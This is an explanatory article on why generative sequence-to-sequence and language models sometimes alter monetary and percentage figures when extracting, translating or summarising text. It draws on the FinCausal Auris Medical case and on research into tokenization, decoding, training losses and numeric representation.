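# Numeric corruption by generative sequence-to-sequence models: why models that rewrite text can alter monetary and percentage values

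## What it means for a model to change a number

Numeric corruption occurs when a model that rewrites text changes an amount or percentage without being asked to. It can happen in any system that generates its output as new text, including systems that extract facts from documents, translate, transcribe speech or write summaries. The words around the changed figure may be entirely faithful to the source, in which case readers can find the error only by comparing the two versions.

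### The Auris Medical case

In *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (2024), da Silva, Yan and colleagues study models that extract causes and effects from text. One of their passages is a stock notice about Auris Medical, a drug company. It gives a consensus price target (the average price analysts expect the share to reach) of $75.00 and a potential upside (the gain from the current price to that target) of 2,383.44%. In its extraction from this passage, a model changed these figures to $9.50 and 655.21%, but reproduced the other thirteen words of the fifteen-word correct answer in their places.

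The passage comes from the data for FinCausal, a series of public competitions. *Financial Document Causality Detection Shared Task (FinCausal 2020)* (Mariko, Abi-Akl et al., 2020) describes an extraction task in which a system receives one to three sentences of 2019 financial news and must return the span that states a cause and the span that states its effect. The annotators concentrated on causal statements that involve a quantified fact, so the data contain many amounts and percentages.

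Da Silva's group had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judge the extraction, and it returned "valid". Human annotators marked the same extraction invalid. Their instructions allowed the wording to vary but ruled out significant discrepancies in numbers, subjects or times. The group classifies the case as hallucination, which they describe as when a model "copies the text correctly but generates incorrect numbers and symbols". In another example, GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake and rejected an extraction that the humans accepted, which added the word "poor" and dropped a trailing phrase. Two chosen examples don't show how often these errors occur, but the failure was troublesome enough that the group later trained its own evaluator.

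The notice allows a check by arithmetic, because the upside depends on the target and the share price:

share price = price target ÷ (1 + upside)

The implied share price is the target divided by one plus the upside, with 2,383.44% written as 23.8344. The source figures give 75.00 ÷ 24.8344, or about $3.02, and the generated figures give 9.50 ÷ 7.5521, or about $1.26. The target fell by a factor of 7.9 and the implied share price by a factor of 2.4, so the false figures are not a rescaling of the true ones. If the model had converted the true figures to another currency, both would have fallen by the same factor and the upside would have stayed at 2,383.44%.

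They are also slightly inconsistent with each other. With a target of $9.50, a price of $1.26 gives an upside of 653.97% and a price of $1.25 gives 660.00%, so no price in whole cents yields 655.21%. In the source, a share price of $3.02 reproduces the 2,383.44% to the last digit. Market prices from the same year do not settle which share price is right, because the printed passage has no date. Edison Group's *Auris Medical Holding* (2019), an investment research note, lists the share at $2.60 on June 4, which is nearer to the source's $3.02. A later Edison Group note lists it at $2.02 on October 15, which is nearer to $1.26.

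The paper does not establish where $9.50 and 655.21% came from. The group collected outputs from two models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Google's FLAN-T5 that it had trained further on the task, and does not attribute this output to either. Baswani, Adibhatla and Shrivastava (2024), in *LTRC_IIITH's Submission for FinCausal-2023 Shared Task*, print a fuller version of the passage, with a row of analyst ratings for Auris (0, 0, 2, 0 and 3.00). Neither false figure appears there, so the model did not simply pick up the wrong number from the same notice. The data contains other notices on this template, including one that gives Conduent, a business services company, a target of $12.64 and an upside of 80.87%. A model could have absorbed the figures from another such notice, but this is a guess.

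The correct answer gives the upside as 2,383.44%, both in the paper's own text and in the passage in Baswani and colleagues. Some plain-text conversions of the paper show it as "2 383 44%" because the conversion dropped the comma and the decimal point. Several dollar signs are also missing from the table of examples in Baswani and colleagues, apparently because the typesetting software treated each one as the start of a formula.

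### How a model writes out an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number from a fixed vocabulary. T5, the Google model family from which FLAN-T5 descends, has a default vocabulary of 32,128 tokens. Hugging Face's *T5*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, describes it as an encoder-decoder model that treats every task as turning one text into another. A short prefix such as "summarize:" specifies the task.

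The encoder is the half that reads. It converts the source into a list of vectors, one for each token, and each vector also reflects the tokens around it. The decoder is the half that writes. It starts from a fixed starting token, consults the encoder's vectors, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, often simply the most probable, and adds it to the output. The decoder then computes a new set of probabilities, this time taking into account the token it has just written, and the cycle repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. For a source x and an output of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

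P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The model generates a figure such as "$75.00" token by token instead of copying it directly from the source, so the figure is correct only if the model selects the right token at every step. Training makes this likely but does not guarantee it. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) reports that a T5 model fine-tuned only to copy numbers scored below 80% on five-digit numbers with repeating digits. GPT-style models have no separate encoder and treat the source and the output so far as one continuous sequence, but they also generate one token at a time.

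Extraction becomes text generation when the model answers by writing out the extracted words after a marker such as "Cause". In labelling, the model likewise writes the label as a word, and it also copies out the labelled phrase if the format requires it.

A tagger instead assigns a label to each token of the source and writes no text. FinLLM Leaderboard's *Causal-CD (Causal Extraction)* defines the causal task this way, with a financial sentence as input and a sequence of CAUSE and EFFECT tags as output. The FinCausal data includes this sentence about an exchange-traded fund: "NYSEARCA FNCL traded down $0.49 on Friday, reaching $40.83." A perfect tagger would divide it as follows, with characters counted from zero.

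| Stretch of the source | Label | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| NYSEARCA FNCL traded down $0.49 on Friday | CAUSE | 0 to 41 |
| comma and space | none | 41 to 43 |
| reaching $40.83. | EFFECT | 43 to 59 |

The tagger marks where a stretch of the source text, called a span, begins and ends, and ordinary software then copies out those characters, for example 43 to 59. The tagger can misplace a boundary, and a span that ends too early can cut "million" off an amount, but the tagger cannot change $40.83 to $48.03.

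Baswani and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same sentence with three different prompts. With the simplest prompt, it gave the effect as "The price of NYSEARCA FNCL reached $40.83." The model had written a new sentence, and the figure happened to stay the same. With the other two, it wrote "reaching $40.83", which looks just like a tagger's answer, although the model had generated every character. Even when instructed to copy, the model still generates its answer and can change the text. The longest prompt required the answer to be a substring of the document, yet for another passage, which began "So far In 2019 EVERY single month", ChatGPT moved the year to the end of the sentence.

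Taggers were once the standard tool for this work. Mariko and colleagues report that every team in the extraction part of FinCausal 2020 used some form of sequence labelling. By 2025 the organisers had made the competition generative, with systems answering questions about causes and effects (Moreno Sandoval, Carbajo Coronado and colleagues, *FinCausal 2025*). One generative model can serve many tasks, and its training data need not record where in a document each answer sits. *Doc2Dict* (2021), for example, trains T5 for information extraction directly on records that a business already holds in its database. With a generative model, however, the decoder has to produce every figure in the answer.

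### Figures, corruption and role errors

A *figure* is a number together with everything that fixes its meaning: the currency or unit, the scale (thousand, million), the sign and the percent mark. These other parts are often easier to corrupt than the digits. One FinCausal passage reports a dividend of "GBX 1.70" a share. GBX stands for pence, so a model that wrote GBP, for pounds, would make the dividend a hundred times larger without changing a digit. Another passage gives a company's quarterly earnings per share as "($0.80)". Accountants put negative amounts in parentheses, so a model that dropped them would turn a loss of 80 cents into a profit.

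*Numeric corruption* is an unrequested change to any part of a figure between the source and the output, where the *source* is the text the model actually received. If a converter strips the punctuation from 2,383.44% in a notice before the model reads it, and the model then reproduces "2 383 44%" exactly, the user has a bad figure, but the model did not corrupt it, and replacing the model would not help.

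Researchers more often use the term "numeric hallucination" or "numerical hallucination", and they define it differently. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024), a study of summaries of financial reports, applies the term to any generated value that is inconsistent with the source data or unsubstantiated by them. This includes fabricated numbers, which correspond to nothing in the report, and the results of faulty calculations. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built on summaries of novels, creates numerical hallucinations on purpose by having a model alter a quantity, age, date or amount in a correct summary, such as changing "60 minutes" to "one minute". These errors are numeric corruption in the strict sense because the output changes an existing figure, whereas a fabricated number may have no original to compare it with. The Auris output is also corruption, because the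 words around each false figure match the source and show which figure belonged there.

A *role error* is a different fault, in which the model reproduces the figure correctly but attaches it to the wrong item, company or period. In the reference answer for the Auris passage, the $75.00 target belongs to the cause and the 2,383.44% upside to the effect. Given the longest prompt, ChatGPT returned the whole sentence, including both figures, as the cause, and gave the introductory text and the table of ratings as the effect. Baswani and colleagues describe such swaps as a recurrent error under all three prompts. A program that looked up 2,383.44% in the source would find it there, even though ChatGPT had put it in the wrong slot. In a table of price targets, the equivalent would be $75.00 entered against Elite Pharmaceuticals, the other company named in the notice. Role errors need a separate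 count because users detect them differently, by checking what the figure describes.

### Changes a user may want

Many differences between a source figure and an output figure are harmless or deliberate. For example, "$1.2bn" and "$1,200,000,000" are the same amount in different notation. Writing both figures out in full, with currency and sign, shows whether only the notation has changed. If the amounts differ, whether the change is acceptable depends on whether the request allowed for it.

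Whether rounding corrupts a number depends on the request. If the source has $1,234,567,890 and the model writes "$1.2bn", the result is suitable for a headline, but in an accountant's ledger it omits $34,567,890. Even when rounding is allowed, the result can be wrong. Depending on the precision requested, 2,383.44% may become 2,383% or 2,400%, but not 2,384%.

Unit conversion adds a calculation. To turn pounds into dollars, a system needs an exchange rate and a date for it, and *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* would class a mistake in this step as an arithmetic error. A model makes a cruder mistake if it answers a request for dollars by writing "$600m" where the source has "£600m". It has changed the currency sign without converting the amount, so this is numeric corruption even though the user asked for a change.

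Some systems rewrite values by design. The database records behind *Doc2Dict* may hold a value in a standard form that differs from its form in the document, and the model learns to write the standard form. Such an extraction can be correct without a single matching character, so the user has to settle the permitted notation, unit and precision before counting errors. The instructions to da Silva's annotators left them to decide which discrepancies were "significant". Exact match scoring requires no such judgment, but it accepts an output only if it equals the reference string. If the reference is "$75.00", it rejects "$75", which is the same amount, as well as "$9.50".

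## Why a model can write a different number from the one it read

T5 repeats a figure by generating it the same way as any other text, so anything that disturbs its choice of words can also change a digit. Researchers have tested several possible causes, mostly with arithmetic and other artificial tasks. Their experiments establish that language models handle numbers unreliably in particular ways, but it is often an inference that these weaknesses also cause miscopied prices.

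### How copying can fail

At each step the decoder draws on two kinds of information. Cross-attention supplies the source: the decoder gives every source token a weight, the weights add up to one, and the result is an average of the encoder's vectors under those weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, the average is close to that token's vector. Self-attention supplies the output so far, including the words just before the figure. The decoder combines the two into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

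P(token) = e^(score of that token) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

This calculation does not restrict the next token to those in the source. Training on examples where the right answer is a copy raises the score of the source's token, but training on ordinary text raises the scores of any tokens that often follow the preceding words. Many digits can plausibly follow "a price target of $".

An example with invented numbers shows how the source and habit compete. Suppose the source has $75.00, the decoder has just written "$", and only "7" and "9" have a real chance of coming next. Each digit's score is its support from the source plus its support from habit, though a real network mixes the two in more complicated ways. Habit adds 1 point to "7" and 2 points to "9", and the source supports only "7".

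| Source's support for "7" | Total for "7" | Total for "9" | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 37.8% |

A model's tendency to write certain digits has little effect when it attends strongly to the right token. If its attention spreads over several amounts in a crowded sentence, the source digit gets less support, and in the last row the model writes the digit it more often produces instead.

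Small risks add up over the tokens of a figure. For six digit tokens, each with an invented probability of 0.999, the product rule from the previous section gives:

0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994

If a figure has six tokens and each is independently right with probability 0.999, the whole figure is right 99.4% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it is right only 94.1% of the time. What these probabilities mean depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to the model's probabilities, it will pick something other than a token with probability 0.999 about once in a thousand draws. If it always takes the most probable token, it will always pick that token, so 0.999 must instead mean the share of cases in which the correct token is the most probable one.

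A wrong digit also affects what follows. The decoder predicts each token partly from those it has already written, so after "$9" it may produce ".50" rather than "5.00". Developers usually train decoders on the correct preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing, so the model gets little training in continuing after its own mistakes. This explanation would fit the Auris Medical case, where $75.00 became another well-formed price, but it is an inference.

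*Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* provides direct evidence that copying can fail. In its copying test, T5 made errors on repeating digits. Such digits probably make it harder for the decoder to track its position in the source, because the digit it has just written matches more than one position there.

*Doc2Dict* reports similar failures on real documents. A review of the errors in a sample of 20 documents found extracted postcodes that were close but not identical to one in the document. In another case the correct value was "Basic Income Earth Network (Bien)", but the model wrote "basic income annually in british pounds". The second phrase resembles a field name, and the input began with a list of field names. The decoder apparently started the right answer, then switched to a different phrase with the same first words. *Doc2Dict* attributes these errors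 to a failure to copy but does not test that explanation.

Language models can also favour particular first digits. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this bias and traced it to web text. In many collections of real-world numbers, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, a pattern called Benford's law. A bias towards small first digits would not explain the Auris figures, though, because their first digits rose from 7 to 9 and from 2 to 6.

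A close choice between tokens also shows in their probabilities. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, gave addition and subtraction problems to two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B. The models tended to give the token they wrote a lower probability when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The same internal components were active in both cases, so the group describes the difference as one of degree. Miscopied figures may not show the same drop in probability, since these models were calculating rather than copying.

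### What training rewards

Developers normally train these models with a loss called cross-entropy, which for each token is:

loss = −ln P(correct token)

If the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105, regardless of how the remaining 0.1 is distributed. For the 7 in $75.00, the loss is the same whether the 0.1 goes to "8" or to "1", although $85.00 is much closer to the correct price than $15.00. The digit's position doesn't affect the loss either, so a probability of 0.9 on the final zero also gives a loss of 0.105, although a mistake there might change the price by only a cent.

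Cross-entropy ignores how far a wrong number is from the correct one, but for copying this is less of a flaw than it seems. An accountant who needs $75.00 cannot use $76.00, and cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the correct token has a probability of 1. A more relevant weakness may be that digits make up so little of most text. In *Regress, Don’t Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) found that number tokens made up 1.5% of the answers in a reading-comprehension dataset, a share they consider roughly typical. The other 98.5% plausibly dominate the average loss, which would let a model score well while still making mistakes with digits, but the count alone does not establish this.

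Zausinger's group proposed adding a second loss, the Number Token Loss, to cross-entropy. The version they prefer multiplies the probability of each number token by its distance from the correct value and adds up the results:

number loss = Σ P(number token) × |correct value − token's value|

For a correct digit of 7, a probability of 0.1 on "8" adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the loss, and the same probability on "1" adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The group multiplies this loss by 0.3 and adds it to cross-entropy. Another version compares the correct value with the model's average prediction, so wrong predictions can cancel out. If the correct digit is 4 and the model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, the average is 4 and the loss is zero. Keeping cross-entropy in the total helps to correct such cases.

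The preferred version raised the accuracy of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, from 64% to 75% on a large set of mathematics questions, and from 36.7% to 43.2% on questions harder than those in training. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The extra loss makes the loss calculation take about 1% longer, and it did not change scores on the reading-comprehension dataset.

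But part of the benefit may come from the tokenizer, which Zausinger's group also changed so that T5 read and wrote numbers one digit at a time. In a separate test with T5-small, this change alone raised accuracy on the harder arithmetic questions from 5% to 9%, and the number loss added one more percentage point. On questions like those in training, the model with single-digit tokens did slightly better without the number loss. The loss also treats every digit position alike, so it penalizes an error in the first digit no more than an error of the same size in the last.

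Another approach changes how the model represents numbers. xVal, one of the methods Zausinger's group compared, replaces every number with the same token and multiplies that token's vector by the number's value. A separate output predicts the value as a continuous quantity. This makes xVal a poor fit for copying, because the prediction almost never equals the correct number exactly. Even when its predictions were rounded to two decimal places, its accuracy on the mathematics questions was 10%. The Regression Transformer keeps separate digits but gives each a fixed vector that reflects its value and position. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 64% for ordinary T5 and 75% for T5 with the number loss.

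Zheng's group argues against teaching models the numerical distance between digits, because digits also appear in dates, addresses and serial numbers, where 3 is no closer to 4 than to 9. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the learned vector for 0 was closer to the vector for 8 than to the vector for 1. Their Digit Entropy Loss therefore leaves out distance and trains the model to choose the correct digit confidently. It also gives more weight to digits further left. Under the paper's default settings, the 7 in $75.00 has a weight of 3, the 5 has a weight of 1, and the two zeros have weights of about 0.98 and 0.96.

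The group trained several open models with this loss and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.3% with cross-entropy, 68.8% with the Number Token Loss and 70.6% with the new loss. CodeLlama-7B improved from 45.2% to 49.0%. Adding distance back into the new loss reduced a smaller Qwen model's average score from 55.1% to 54.3%, which supports the group's argument.

The new loss did not improve accuracy in every digit position. On GSM8K, it raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy in the hundreds place from 63.7% to 67.2%. Accuracy stayed at 61.7% in the ten-thousands place and fell from 66.4% to 64.9% in the thousands place, even though the loss gives these two places the most weight. The wrong digits in both places were closer to the right ones on average, but they would still need correcting wherever exact figures are required.

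By October 2026, researchers were also using number-aware losses for forecasting. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict households' economic behaviour, found that the Number Token Loss improved predictions of amounts and probabilities over ordinary fine-tuning. All of these studies test models on calculating or estimating numbers. They show that the training loss affects numerical accuracy, but they don't test whether a different loss would stop a model from changing a figure in its source.

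### How the tokenizer splits a figure

T5's tokenizer uses a method called Unigram, which gives each token in its vocabulary a probability based on a large body of text. It splits a new string into the sequence of tokens whose probabilities have the highest product. A digit string that was common in that text may have its own token, while a rarer string of the same length is split into several. How a number is split therefore depends on how often its parts appeared in the text and has little to do with place value.

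*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) gives a hypothetical case in which a tokenizer splits "132" into "1" and "32", but "232" into "23" and "2". The model would have to learn that a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two, and that the same digit can be in a different place each time. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of $799, which one common kind of tokenizer splits into "79" and "9". The neighbouring amount, $800, shares no number token with it.

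Punctuation adds more ways to split a number. A tokenizer could split 1,214 into "1", "," and "214", or keep the comma attached to a digit. It could likewise separate or attach the decimal point, currency sign and percent sign in $75.00 and 2,383.44%. The split depends on the model's vocabulary file, and a user can see it by printing the tokens.

T5's tokenizer replaces anything outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, according to Hugging Face's documentation. *Doc2Dict* reports that the curly brackets "{" and "}" were missing from the vocabulary and assigns spare tokens to them. If two currency signs were missing, the encoder would receive the same token for both, and the decoder would have to guess the currency from the surrounding words. Some other tokenizers avoid this by splitting an unfamiliar character into bytes. Before using T5 on financial text, a user should run each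 currency sign through the tokenizer and back to find any that are missing.

Nogueira's group tested how number format affects T5-base when it is trained to add. They gave it only 1,000 examples at a time and wrote the same numbers in different ways. The table shows some of their formats for 832.

| Format | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 832 | Poor even with two digits, zero from five digits upwards |
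| 8 3 2 | Much better, but down to zero at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 (padded to a fixed length) | About 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40% to 60% from 5 to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

The last format states the place value of every digit, so "8 10e2" means 8 hundreds. Since the model and the sums stayed the same, the experiment shows that the written form of a number can determine whether T5 learns to handle it. With enough training data, however, every format reached at least 97% accuracy, so an awkward tokenizer mainly slows learning and increases the amount of training data needed.

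In *Investigating Numeracy Learning Ability of a Text-to-Text Transfer Model*, Pal and Baral (2021) tested T5 on a task closer to extraction, turning numbers written in words into digits. With about 4,900 training examples, writing the digits separately raised exact-match accuracy from 45.3% to 69.7% for T5-small and from 98.1% to 100% for T5-large. With about 900 examples, T5-base improved from 37.2% to 73.6%, but T5-small failed almost completely either way. The errors look like copying mistakes, such as "one thousand nine hundred ninety" becoming 1919.

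They also asked T5 for the smallest number in a list, which requires it to choose a number and then copy it. For one list the answer was 52746, but T5 wrote 52723, which was not in the list. Its first three digits match the correct answer and its last two match another entry, 52823, so the decoder may have begun copying one number and finished with the other. For another list, T5 returned 32373 instead of 15379. Because 32373 was in the list, T5 had copied correctly but chosen the wrong number, as in a role error. Exact match scores both answers as zero.

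The clearest evidence linking tokenisation to copying errors is an experiment in *Doc2Dict*. T5-base had to put whole numbers into a standard format, such as turning "123456789" into "123,456,789.00". The digits and their order stay the same, so the model only has to add commas and ".00". After 50,000 training examples, it still failed on 5% of the numbers. The developers suspected that adding commas changed how the tokenizer grouped the digits, so the model could not simply reuse the tokens it had read. When they made every digit its own token, the task became trivial.

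Other tests in the same paper fit this explanation. The model learned to convert dates almost perfectly from 2,500 examples, but after 50,000 it still made errors in 2.5% of cases when lowercasing names, which also changes how a tokenizer splits them. On two sets of real documents, removing the commas after numbers in the source raised the extraction score from 0.533 to 0.561 and from 0.797 to 0.809. The main system did not use single-character tokens because they made sequences much longer. *BioT5+* (2024), a T5 model for biology and chemistry, did use them for numbers because T5's own splits were inconsistent.

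Newer models split numbers more regularly, in one of two ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, early versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead take groups of three digits from left to right, as *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes. This makes all numbers of the same length split alike, but the groups often don't line up with the commas that people write:

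- 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.
- 1,234,567 has the digit groups 1, 234 and 567.

The two versions share no digit groups, so a model that adds the commas has the same difficulty as T5 in the *Doc2Dict* experiment. It may make more errors as a result, but this is an inference, because the experiment used only T5 and larger models have had far more training.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, scores this mismatch by comparing the tokenizer's boundaries with those of three-digit groups counted from the right. For 1234567, the left-to-right method gets neither boundary right. *TokEval* also measures how much a tokenizer's splits vary among numbers of equal length. The variability is zero if it splits every five-digit number the same way, and one bit if it splits half of them one way and half another.

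A model that reads numbers as single-digit tokens still has to combine the digits into a quantity. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) cites a large version of FLAN-T5 with single-digit tokens that lost 10% in performance when the numbers in a question appeared in thousands instead of as plain integers. Tables in financial documents often give amounts in thousands or millions, so a model could copy the digits accurately and still get the amount wrong.

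### What survives the encoder

If the encoder's vectors represent a figure poorly, good attention from the decoder will not help. Researchers investigate this by training small networks, called probes, to recover a particular fact from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. If a probe succeeds, the information must be present, but if it fails, the information is either missing or in a form the probe cannot detect.

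White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, applied this method to eight summarisation models, including one from the T5 family. The probes had six tasks:

- **Percentages:** turn "10.3%" into 0.103.
- **Basis points:** turn "15 basis points" into 0.0015. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.
- **Scale:** recover the logarithm of an amount such as "15.3 billion".
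- **Ranges:** recover both ends of a range such as "27.3-65.1".
- **Addition:** calculate the sum of two numbers.
- **Units:** identify which of 173 units accompanies a number.

For each test, White generated 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and repeated the procedure five times with new data. White compared the summarisers with random vectors, BERT (a Google language model not trained to summarise), and an untrained copy of BERT. The table gives the average error for inputs between 0 and 99.9, measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

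| Source of the vectors | Percentages | Basis points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 9.37 | 1.63 | 2,652 |
| Untrained BERT | 9.46 | 0.09 | 1,130 |
| Trained BERT | 5.62 | 0.31 | 982 |
| T5 | 11.71 | 0.13 | 1,419 |
| Pegasus (XSum version) | 9.76 | 0.11 | 1,466 |
| BART (XSum version) | 5.33 | 0.20 | 1,478 |
| ProphetNet | 4.60 | 0.08 | 1,248 |

Four of the eight summarisers, including T5, did worse than random vectors on percentages. All eight did better than random vectors on basis points and ranges, but BERT often did as well as the summarisers or better. The probe identified at least 99% of units from T5's encoder output. For two versions of BART and a smaller model derived from it, accuracy on units fell to between 43% and 73% when the numbers went up to 999.9. White concludes that the encoders represent quantities poorly and that this probably contributes to false figures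 in summaries.

The range scores are of little use for judging how accurately an encoder stores a range. If the endpoints were spread evenly between 0 and 99.9, a probe that always answered 50 would have an error of about 29, but the reported errors are between 982 and 2,652. Either the errors are on a different scale or the probes failed to learn the task.

Copying a figure is also different from recovering its value. To copy "10.3%", the decoder must identify the tokens and their order, but it need not represent their value, 0.103. Giving each token a random vector would be enough to identify it, although such vectors contain no information about quantity. White did not test whether the models with the worst probe scores also changed the most figures, and left that question to later research.

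Later probes have been much more successful. Kadlčík's group studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Instead of treating the models' input vectors as placing numbers along a line, as earlier work had, the group designed its probe for a wave pattern, in which a number corresponds to positions on several repeating cycles, much as the hands of a clock together show the time. The probe recovered the numbers from the vectors almost perfectly, with OLMo 2 32B as the main exception. When the group tested it on random and shuffled vectors as a control, its accuracy fell to zero.

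The same study provides evidence that a model's poor representation of a number can cause errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe failed on four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted the vectors for these four to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is a small experiment on arithmetic, but it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect, which White's comparison does not.

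In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used probes to recover numbers from every layer of six models as they processed ordinary sentences containing values such as measurements and times. In most cases the probes recovered more than 90% of the numbers. Nearly all the results below 80% came from a model's first or last layer. This makes it less likely that such models lose an ordinary whole number while reading it, and more likely that the error occurs when they write it out. None of the six is an encoder-decoder model like T5.

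### When a familiar number displaces the source

If a company often appeared next to a certain revenue figure in the training data, or a phrase often appeared next to amounts of a certain size, the model can also write a number that fits those patterns instead of the one in the document. This is a special case of the competition described earlier, where the habit is to write a specific remembered value.

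T5 can produce plausible figures without a source. In another of their tests, Pal and Baral trained it to fill in a number hidden from a news headline or market comment. T5-large scored about 80 out of 100 on predicting the order of magnitude. In a headline about a Walmart Foundation gift to a charity, T5 wrote $100000 where the hidden amount was $10000. For a share with a last price of 130150 and a bid of 128000, it gave an asking price of 138000 instead of 131000. A reader would have no obvious reason to doubt either figure in an extraction. If the decoder stops following the source halfway through a sentence, the number it writes may look just as plausible. It may also swap one currency or unit for another, because they occur in similar phrases.

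The range of numbers in the training data also matters. After training on numbers below 10,000, T5-large correctly converted 98.1% of new numbers in that range from words to digits, but only 1.9% of larger numbers. Splitting numbers into separate digits raised accuracy on the larger numbers to 10.1%. In one case, "eight hundred fifty five thousand five hundred fifty seven" became 8557. Pal and Baral attribute an error of this kind to the model fitting an unfamiliar number into the four-digit range of its training data. A model fine-tuned to extract amounts from small invoices might make similar errors on a much larger invoice, although the invoice would supply the digits, which Pal and Baral's test did not.

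*Doc2Dict* reports the nearest example from document extraction, which involves a place name rather than a number. The source gave the town as "Sutton", and the model wrote "Sutton-upon-Thames". The paper describes this as a plausible but invalid continuation of a name in the text. The model may have produced the error from a general pattern alone, since "upon-Thames" is a common ending for English town names.

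A controlled test could separate memory from other causes. A tester would replace a widely published figure in a passage, such as a large company's annual revenue, with another of the same length, and ask the model to extract the new figure. The tester would then do the same with a passage about an invented company. If the model gave the published figure for the real company but copied the new one for the invented company, memory would be the likely cause. If it made as many errors for one company as for the other, and the wrong figures matched nothing published, the cause would more likely be copying or tokenisation.

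## The kinds of error to look for

A copying error, an awkward token split and a memorized amount can all produce the same wrong figure, so a user can rarely tell the cause from the output. Comparing the output with the source does show which part of the figure changed, and the user can check for each kind of change separately.

Researchers in text-to-speech and machine translation studied these errors first. Text-to-speech software has to turn "£5" into "five pounds" before reading it aloud, and Sproat and Jaitly trained neural networks to do this in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016). *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents translation tests aimed only at numbers, and *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports how language models handle the same problem. Most of the examples in the table come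 from these three studies. The others come from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), which examines exam questions that translation has distorted, and from the financial summaries in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*.

| Kind of error | Source | Output | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit changed, dropped or repeated | 1000009 people | 100009 people | Wang and colleagues |
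| Decimal or thousands separator misread | 9,756.001 miles | 9.756.001 Meilen (in German, about 9.8 million miles) | Wang and colleagues |
| Scale changed | $350 billion (written in Chinese) | $35 billion | Tang and colleagues |
| Currency or unit swapped | £900 million | nine hundred million euros | Sproat and Jaitly |
| Percent, percentage point and basis point confused | margin fell 150 basis points to 28.3% | margin fell 1.5% to 28.3% (constructed) | source sentence from *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* |
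| Sign lost or reversed | 600 C.E.–1450 C.E. | 600 to 1450 B.C.E. (written in French) | *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* |
| Figure invented | no matching figure | net income of $39 million | *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* |
| Role error | net profit of $50 million | revenue "reaching $50 million" | Tang and colleagues |

Dropping a digit usually makes an amount about ten times too small, but changing a digit may barely alter it. One of Sproat and Jaitly's networks read 60 as "six", and another read 33 rpm as "thirty two revolutions per minute". A reader is more likely to notice the first mistake.

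A character-by-character comparison can miss separator errors. German uses the comma for decimals and the period for thousands, so "85,619 Stunden" means a little under 86 hours. All three systems that Wang and colleagues tested turned this flight time into "85,619 hours", which is nearly ten years. The number is written identically in the source and the output, but the amount is a thousand times too large.

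The basis-point example adds a made-up error to a real sentence about a coatings company, because none of the three speech and translation studies includes an example of this error. If the margin fell by 150 basis points, or 1.5 percentage points, to 28.3%, it was previously 29.8%. A proportional fall of 1.5% to the same figure would put the earlier margin at about 28.7% (28.3 ÷ 0.985).

Evidence on sign errors is also limited. Tang and colleagues included 83 negative numbers in English and 41 in Chinese, such as "minus two" and "-105". On average, their models translated 94.4% of these correctly into Chinese and 93.7% into English. The results do not distinguish lost signs from changed digits, and they provide little evidence about negative amounts in parentheses.

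Google Translate made the role error. It left out the words "net profit" and so attached the $50 million to revenue: "revenue last year exceeded $100 billion, reaching $50 million". All the amounts were right, and Tang's group describes Google Translate as the only system that translated the sentence accurately.

### Fluent errors in text-to-speech

In speech research, text normalization means converting written forms into words. Sproat and Jaitly took 1.1 billion words of English and 290 million words of Russian from Wikipedia and used Kestrel, Google's largely rule-based system, to produce the spoken forms. They manually checked about 1,000 examples and estimated that Kestrel was wrong in 0.1% of English cases and 2.1% of Russian ones.

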